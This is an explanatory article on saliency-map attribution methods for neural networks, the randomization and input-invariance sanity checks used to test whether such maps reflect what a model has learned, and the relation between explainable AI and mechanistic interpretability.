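# Saliency-map failures and the split between explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

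## Saliency maps and the people who studied them around 2017

A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each part of one input by its supposed importance to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches, and the map is usually a heatmap. For a sentence, the parts are words. Researchers took up such maps for deep neural networks in earnest around 2013, when the networks had become very good at recognising images but nobody could follow how they reached their answers. The maps often looked convincing, but between 2017 and 2019 researchers found that some of them depended surprisingly little on what the network had learned. At that time, the people who made the maps were often colleagues of those who later gave them up to study the network's internal workings.

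### One image classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection in which each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. Given a new photograph, the network computes one number per label, called a *class score*, and predicts the label with the highest score. The correct label was among the five highest-scoring labels about 82% of the time.

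The network turns a photograph into scores through several layers of simple arithmetic. A unit in one layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, then adds up the results and a constant. Most layers then apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one photograph to the next. Everything the network has learned is therefore in its weights, and a map that ignores them cannot show any of it.

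The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one input value or internal value changes slightly. A procedure called backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the score, layer by layer. Engineers use it in training to find out how to adjust each weight. To make a saliency map they hold the weights still and ask about the pixels instead. One backward pass gives a number for every pixel, and the map shows the size of that number:

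$$M_c(x)=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three gradient magnitudes. They justified the formula by starting with a linear model, $S_c(x)=w_c^{T}x+b_c$, where a pixel with a large weight matters more than one with a small weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any single image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

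Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to enter ImageNet's 2013 contest for locating objects. They fed the maps to a colour-segmentation program and drew boxes around the resulting regions. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though they had not trained on object locations. This is decent evidence that the gradient tends to be large where the object is, but much weaker evidence about why the network chose its label, since a map can locate a dog without showing what made the network answer "dog".

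### The other methods

The gradient can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though only that input could have raised the output.

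*Input times gradient* multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explained the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In a linear model, it is exactly the term that the input adds to the score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, say it can address saturation, but in the example above it gives $2\times 0$, which is still zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, pointed out that if the software encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never light up in the map, however much the network relies on it. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper whether or not the gradient had any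 edges in it.

*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of information (often a black image), and runs in a straight line to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

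where $x'$ is the baseline. In the one-ReLU example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the input gets $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call that property completeness. In practice software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

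*Guided Backpropagation* alters the backward pass itself. Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the way forward and a signal $R$ arrives from the layer above on the way back. The ordinary gradient lets $R$ through if $z$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition:

$$R_{\text{below}}=R\cdot\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted to block the contribution of units that push down the activation under study, and they got very crisp pictures. They also noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. Because the formula discards negative signals, the method cannot identify evidence against a class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

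*Grad-CAM* stops short of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the kind in this example, each unit type scans the whole image and produces a grid of activations, a feature map. Call the $k$-th map in the last convolutional layer $A^k$, with $Z$ positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, then adds up the maps with those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

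In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance high-level content, such as parts of objects, with information about where things are. The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used, so they also offered Guided Grad-CAM, which restores detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The argument for Grad-CAM is that it works, and the interpretability researcher David Bau remarks in a teaching chapter, *Salience Maps* (2024), that it has no simple theoretical justification of the sort Integrated Gradients has.

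*SmoothGrad* targets the speckle in raw gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues show a gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle in which bright pixels lie scattered all over the frame. They suspected that gradients jump about at very small scales, and checked by moving from one image to another that no person could tell apart from it. The gradient for a single pixel changed a great deal on the way. So they add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat, and average:

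$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually worked well, and averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. $M_c$ can be the plain gradient or another gradient-based map, so SmoothGrad can also be combined with the other methods.

LIME and SHAP, two other methods that are often cited, don't need gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random patches or words from the input, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each feature by its average effect on the expected prediction across every order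 in which the features could be added.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues built a case where an explanation can be one without the other. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A saliency map that marked the ears and muzzle would be more plausible than one that marked the snow, but only the snow map would be faithful.

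Smilkov and colleagues conceded that speckled gradient maps might be accurate, since pixels scattered across the image might really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing the speckle away makes the map look better but less accurate. They argued that the speckle was meaningless local fluctuation but called this a conjecture, and people's preference for the smoothed maps doesn't show whether it is correct.

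Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness separately. They observed that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the whole model, which would be useless to a reader, so they asked only whether a map is accurate for inputs close to the image in question. As a reference they used occlusion, which covers patches of the image one at a time and records how far the score moves. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps (1 for identical orderings, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. But 0.254 is low, and it measures agreement with another kind of saliency map, which involves arbitrary choices of its own. Bau asks, for example, why the patch should be a grey square and not a circle or a blur.

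### Why there is no correct map to compare against

Saliency maps for deep networks are hard to grade because there is no right answer to compare them with. Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and each needs an importance score, but the network has produced only one prediction to explain. Requiring the scores to add up to the prediction still leaves infinitely many solutions.

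A second toy example from Sundararajan and colleagues suggests that even a full understanding of the network would not pick out the right scores. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the path from the baseline to the input and so determines the output. The Shapley approach gives each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output until the other has been raised. We know everything about this function, but no fact about it decides between the two answers, because "importance" isn't precise enough to have a single value here. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference somewhat subjective.

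Testing maps by experiment is also difficult. If a researcher deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and the score collapses, the map may have found the important pixels, or the deletion may have produced an image so unlike the training photographs that the network breaks down. Comparing maps with boxes that people draw around objects is no more reliable, because a classifier may also use context, such as the leaf a butterfly sits on. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty map from a faulty model or from the damage the test itself does to the image. They therefore wrote down axioms, properties that any sensible method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. One axiom is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same map. Such axioms rule out some methods, but Wang and colleagues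 caution that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers that could use at most ten words of any product review. They therefore knew which words counted, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. This test works only for models simple enough to read directly, and a method that does well on them may do badly on a deep network.

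Most researchers judged saliency maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, who stated that no ground truth existed, followed earlier work in doing the same. One of their two criteria was whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a reasonable test of whether a map looks plausible, but it would give a faithful map of the wolf classifier a lower rating for highlighting snow.

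### Explainable AI and the Distill group

Explainable AI is the research community that explains model decisions to users, developers and regulators. Its best-known sponsor was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which began a four-year explainable AI program in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its intended users, such as the operator of an autonomous vehicle or an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on an AI system's recommendation. The program aimed to help these users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their systems. It judged explanations by whether they helped the user, and planned experiments with people to measure this.

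Trust is also a recurring theme in the methods papers, and the word appears in the LIME paper's title. Developers wanted maps for debugging. Selvaraju and colleagues used image-search results to train a classifier to tell doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and they then found that 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After they rebalanced the training pictures, accuracy on new ones rose from 82% to 90%. The remaining motive was accountability. Adebayo and colleagues mention regulatory requirements and detecting bias, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds checks on privacy. All of these aims need faithful maps, because a plausible but unfaithful map would create unwarranted trust in the model.

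In the other approach, later named *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to work out the computations inside a network from its weights and activations. They typically study *circuits*, which are groups of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For instance, units that respond to wheels and units that respond to windows might feed into a unit that responds to cars. A saliency map could highlight the wheels in one photograph of a car, while a circuit would show how the network gets from wheels to "car" and should hold for other photographs too.

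Both approaches have roots in the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues. Besides the saliency map, it described how to generate an image that maximizes a class score, showing what the network associates with that class in general. Chris Olah, a researcher at Google's deep-learning group Google Brain, and a few collaborators developed this idea and applied it to units deep inside networks. They published in Distill, an interactive online journal that Olah had helped found. Olah had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of ways AI systems might cause accidents. The group connected interpretability and safety in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which suggested that people might one day inspect how a model reaches its decisions and correct the reasoning as well as the answer. The article also used attribution heavily, though it often assigned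 credit to internal units, whereas a saliency map assigns it to pixels.

In 2017 and 2018 the two groups would have been hard to separate. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both came from Google, where Olah worked. Been Kim co-wrote *SmoothGrad* and then *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, most of whose authors were at Google Brain. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote *SmoothGrad*, had written for Distill. DARPA also funded work beyond heatmaps. Gunning's program update from November 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists a team that included two of Grad-CAM's inventors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra. The team planned to combine Grad-CAM with labels for the meaning of individual neurons and with "audit trails" that trace the most strongly activated path through a network to a given output.

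## Randomization tests: do the maps depend on what the model learned?

Researchers have no correct map to grade a saliency map against, but they can more easily test whether the map depends on what the network learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that reflects this learning should change when researchers replace the weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018. The weight test randomizes a trained network's weights, and the label test trains a network on scrambled labels. Both tests need only two maps of the same image and a way to compare them.

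### Replacing the weights

In *cascading randomization*, the experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working back toward the input until no learned weights remain. They compute a new map after randomizing each layer. In *independent randomization*, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

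The largest network that Adebayo and colleagues used in their main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues randomized this network in 17 steps. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

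They compared maps in four ways. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of pixels by score. They computed it on signed scores and again on absolute values, where a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images window by window. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero. Zero is therefore the benchmark for pure noise, but two unrelated maps can score much higher if both carry traces of the same image.

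### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced practically the same map on every architecture and dataset, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps for the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could learn nothing from them about how the trained network estimates age.

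For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the pixel values in the maps. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, as did SSIM and HOG similarity. When signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still marked the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against "junco" had become arbitrary.

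Grad-CAM's pass depends on the similarity metric. On SSIM, its curve for Inception is at the top of the plot, next to those of the two methods that failed, so someone who had used only SSIM would have failed Grad-CAM too. Its SSIM scores may be high because its maps are smooth and coarse, and smooth maps tend to score as similar.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive importance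 to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and input times gradient maps again kept the shape of the digit but had scrambled signs. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

### How two different networks give the same picture

A linear model with four pixels is enough to reproduce the split result. Let the image be $x=(1,0,1,0)$, so two pixels are white and two are black. Let the trained weights be $w=(2,-1,3,1)$ and the random ones $r=(-1,2,-2,0.5)$. The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so input times gradient gives

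$$x\odot w=(2,0,3,0),\qquad x\odot r=(-1,0,-2,0)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. On absolute values the maps are $(2,0,3,0)$ and $(1,0,2,0)$. Both rank the third pixel highest, the first pixel next and the black pixels last, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs the order reverses exactly and the correlation is −1. Someone looking at heatmaps of absolute values would think the two models agreed, when in fact each white pixel raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

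The perfect correlation of 1 was partly luck. If the first pixel had ranked above the third under the random weights, the correlation on absolute values would have been 0.78. That is still high because the two black pixels get zero in both maps whatever the weights are. The plain gradient has no such zeros, and its rank correlation on absolute values here is about 0.39.

Adebayo and colleagues make a similar argument for linear models in general: after randomization the gradient map is white noise, while the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input image. Their derivation contains a slip. They write the integral for Integrated Gradients with an extra factor of $\alpha$, which gives $(x-x')\odot w/2$, where $x'$ is the baseline. But the gradient of a linear function is $w$ at every point of the path, so the standard definition gives

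$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-x')\odot w$$

Only this version's scores add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires. The slip halves every score, so it doesn't affect the argument.

Multiplication by the input can't explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't do it. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the convolutional structure of the network might be responsible. They took a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, which slides over a greyscale image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums everything up. The gradient for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is

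$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. Two pixels can have different gradients only if the nine ReLUs around them have different on-off patterns. In a patch of uniform brightness all nine receive the same value, so they are all on or all off, and the map is flat. Along an edge some are on and some are off, and the map shows a line. A random filter can produce this just as a trained one can.

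The plain gradient also traces edges in this small network, but it passed the test on Inception. The analysis shows that the architecture alone can produce edges in a map, but not which methods will fail on a deep network. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers.

They also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. The images looked strikingly alike, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which barely responded to randomization. Edges in a photograph often lie on the object that the label names, so an edge map of a dog looks like a plausible explanation for "dog". A viewer who expects the network to use the dog will take the map as confirmation. This is a good reason to distrust visual inspection, but it isn't evidence that networks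 ignore edges, because a faithful map of a network that relies on outlines would also look like an edge map.

### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

The test had critics before its best-known version appeared. Earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper, reported that random networks gave explanations similar to those of trained ones. It measured similarity by rank correlation and found "remarkable consistency" through much of the cascade, even for the gradient. That June, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the similarity was due to two choices in the analysis, at least for their own method on MNIST.

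Counting pixels that are zero in every map can raise the rank correlation between maps. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives each black pixel a score of exactly zero for any network. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of unrelated positive vectors as long as an MNIST image and set the same half of the entries to zero in both. The rank correlation was above 0.8. When they compared only the nonzero pixels of real images, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, and levelled off around 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplication by the image. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gave products with an average correlation of 0.424, because brighter pixels tend to get larger scores in both.

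The other choice was to drop the signs. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0. Sundararajan and Taly therefore recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. In their pictures of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit flip from positive to negative as the network becomes random. The sum of the scores also shrinks towards zero, but rescaling every map to the same range hides this.

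The October paper included signed comparisons and concluded that the gradient passed. It still criticized Integrated Gradients, because people look at the pictures and the pictures hardly changed. The signed scores clearly depend on the weights, so Integrated Gradients does not ignore the model. But someone looking at an ordinary heatmap might not notice the difference, and neither paper tested this on people. Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that their method was untrustworthy, without claiming that it was trustworthy.

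If the input multiplier keeps the bird visible, removing it should make the bird disappear. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) dropped the factor $(x-x')$ from Integrated Gradients and repeated the cascade on an Inception network. From the third layer on, the maps looked random, and their SSIM was almost half that of the standard version. This is strong evidence that the multiplier was responsible. Without it, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, a property that was a main attraction of the method.

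Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on text, using BERT, a language model they trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the word's importance is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, leaving little of the input's own pattern. Both versions of Integrated Gradients now changed as soon as the top layer was randomized, with a median similarity close to zero, so a method that fails the test on images may pass it on text.

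*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based weather models, includes a version of the test that checks for the multiplier directly. It compares the trained network's map with maps from five random networks, and compares each of these maps with the input. The second comparison would reveal a map that mostly copies the input. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient both did well in that comparison.

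### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a random network and a trained one can produce matching maps through no fault of the saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit in the middle. A random network that preserves the shape of its input may well produce a map that highlights the digit, which is also correct for a trained network. They suspected a similar effect in ImageNet, where a single centred object often fills the picture.

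They put the point in terms of causal inference. The task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter makes maps for. To isolate the effect of the network on the map of an image $x$, one has to compare networks task by task:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the probability is that of the task given the image. The original weight test is the special case with only one task, the natural one, such as naming the digit.

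Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that should make a trained network rely on particular parts of the image. In one, they deleted half of the digit from half of the MNIST images and trained a network to identify the damaged images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. For the hardest task, they paired small ImageNet photographs, with only one photograph in each pair determining the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy. When an espresso was paired with a baboon, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization test on all of these tasks, as did the plain gradient.

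This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. But the original finding stands for an ordinary photograph of one object, where the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The evidence also consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more modestly that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart once the tasks are fair.

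The test's result depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three systems that draw boxes around objects, and scored how much the maps changed on six visual criteria. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each with and without SmoothGrad, all scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0. On an older one, Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The results differ partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the rule that makes Guided Backpropagation different never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. Size can matter too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that, for every method except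 Grad-CAM, maps changed more in a 101-layer network than in an 18-layer one of the same family.

### Noise, and the layers that stay trained

Researchers soon began to use the weight test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change means a better map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against this practice in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, beginning with evidence that conflicted with the weight test. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, although all three beat it on the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also beat those three methods on the blurring test. LRP passes the score back through the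 network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Several of the critics had invented LRP, so like Sundararajan and Taly they had a method to defend.

Their first explanation is noise. For a patch from map $A$ and the same patch from map $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares the patches' average values by a term that compares their patterns. The pattern term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c}$$

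where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and this fraction shrinks to almost nothing. Noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score on a test that rewards dissimilarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so the gradient's good score may partly reflect its speckle.

The other explanation is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network as it was. If the trained lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the random layers above can't recover it, so a faithful map should leave it out both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If random weights connect two groups of units of the same size to the next layer, and one group is at least 10 times as active as the other, the formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives a probability of about 3% that the weaker group contributes more.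 Architectures with skip connections preserve even more, because these connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back in afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so there was no reason to expect its map to change much.

A recent experiment makes the effect visible. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases from photographs, reports the rank correlation between the original map and the map after each step of the cascade:

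| Random so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| + last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| + blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| + blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| + blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| + blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" because its map mostly reflects low-level image structure, whatever the classifier has learned. But the correlation was only 0.26 at the last randomization step, even though the image was unchanged. The numbers better fit Binder and colleagues' account, in which the map stays similar as long as most of the trained layers remain intact.

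That account doesn't cover the last step of a cascade, where no trained layer remains and so no trained activations can keep the map in place. Guided Backpropagation still produced the same X-ray map there. Binder and colleagues have a good case against ranking methods by how much their maps change partway through the cascade, but a much weaker one for defending a method whose maps survive complete randomization. They agree that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map at all. They also concede that blurring patches is an imperfect test too, because different ways of altering an image give different results.

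### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the speckle. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that no trained early layers shape the result. As expected, the gradient-based methods scored worse and Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging works as intended, noise explains only around a tenth of the difference between methods.

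The Efficient version drops similarity altogether. It randomizes the whole network at once and asks how much more complex the map has become:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after randomization, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores with $B$ bins, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. A random network's output carries less information, so the map should become more disordered and $q$ should be positive. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

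A flaw in this measure is reason to be cautious about the reversal. The Efficient version avoids a biased comparison between maps by using a histogram, which records how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If randomization moved every highlight from the dog to the sky without changing the scores themselves, the map would be completely different, but $q$ would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the randomization tests themselves by disturbing the inputs or the weights. They checked whether a test's results held steady when the disturbance was slight and changed when it was severe. A perfect test would score 1. The Efficient version beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, but its scores were only 0.55 to 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. In some settings, a map of pure noise did not rank last. Every real method's maps changed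 somewhat under randomization, so all the methods passed on a yes-or-no basis, but they all did poorly in absolute terms.

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse a result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier with a built-in saliency map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, a clear failure by that measure. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative. The map is smooth and has no negative values, and the cosine similarity between such maps is high almost regardless of where their peaks are.

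### What a pass and a failure establish

A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a heatmap. Changing one weight would change the whole picture, so the program would get top scores on both tests while explaining nothing. Passing therefore shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

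A failure is more informative, within limits. It means that, for the network, images and similarity measure tested, the map is about the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The map is then unsuitable for debugging the network or finding out what it learned from its data. The cause remains uncertain, because the method may ignore the weights, or the trained and random networks may respond to the same pixels. The second explanation is plausible because random networks preserve a lot of their input. Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper cites an experiment in which a simple classifier, using only the features of a random network, misclassified just 2% of MNIST digits. For Guided Backpropagation, separate evidence against the method itself comes from a mathematical result showing that it partly reconstructs the input image.

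Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a first step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and acknowledged that a map reflecting only the architecture could still be useful for questions about the architecture. Others treated the result as a verdict. By May 2019, passing the tests had become a selling point, as in the title *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019).

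Later work describes the test more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists the weight test as one of many measures of faithfulness. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after complete randomization, which avoids the problem of trained lower layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the known shortcomings of randomizing from the top and calls the test a complementary diagnostic. But it then randomizes only the last three layers of a network, and says that the version of its own method whose maps changed most performed "best".

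## Altered inputs and altered models: maps that change when the prediction does not

The weight test changes what a network has learned and checks whether the map changes too. In the autumn of 2017, a year before that test became well known, two groups of researchers tried the reverse. They changed something that shouldn't matter, kept the prediction the same, and found that the map often changed anyway. One group changed the numbers that encode an image, and the other changed the image itself by an amount too small to notice. The results are similar, but they support different conclusions about what is at fault.

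### The same function in different units

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a requirement they called *input invariance*: an explanation should stay the same under an input change that does not affect the model. To test it, they added the same vector $m$ to every input and corrected the constants in the network's first layer to cancel it. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ computes $w^Tx+b$. If its input becomes $x+m$ and its constant becomes $b-w^Tm$, it computes

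$$w^T(x+m)+b-w^Tm=w^Tx+b$$

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the output and the gradient are the same for every image.

A model with one input shows how input times gradient can change when the prediction does not. Let $f(x)=2x$ and $x=1$. The output is 2, the gradient is 2, and input times gradient is $1\times2=2$. Now subtract 1 from every input and adjust the model to compensate. The same input becomes $x'=0$, and the model becomes $f'(x')=2x'+2$ (the prime marks the shifted version, not a derivative). The output and gradient are still 2, but input times gradient is now $0\times2=0$. The input's attribution has dropped from the whole output to zero, although only the input's encoding has changed.

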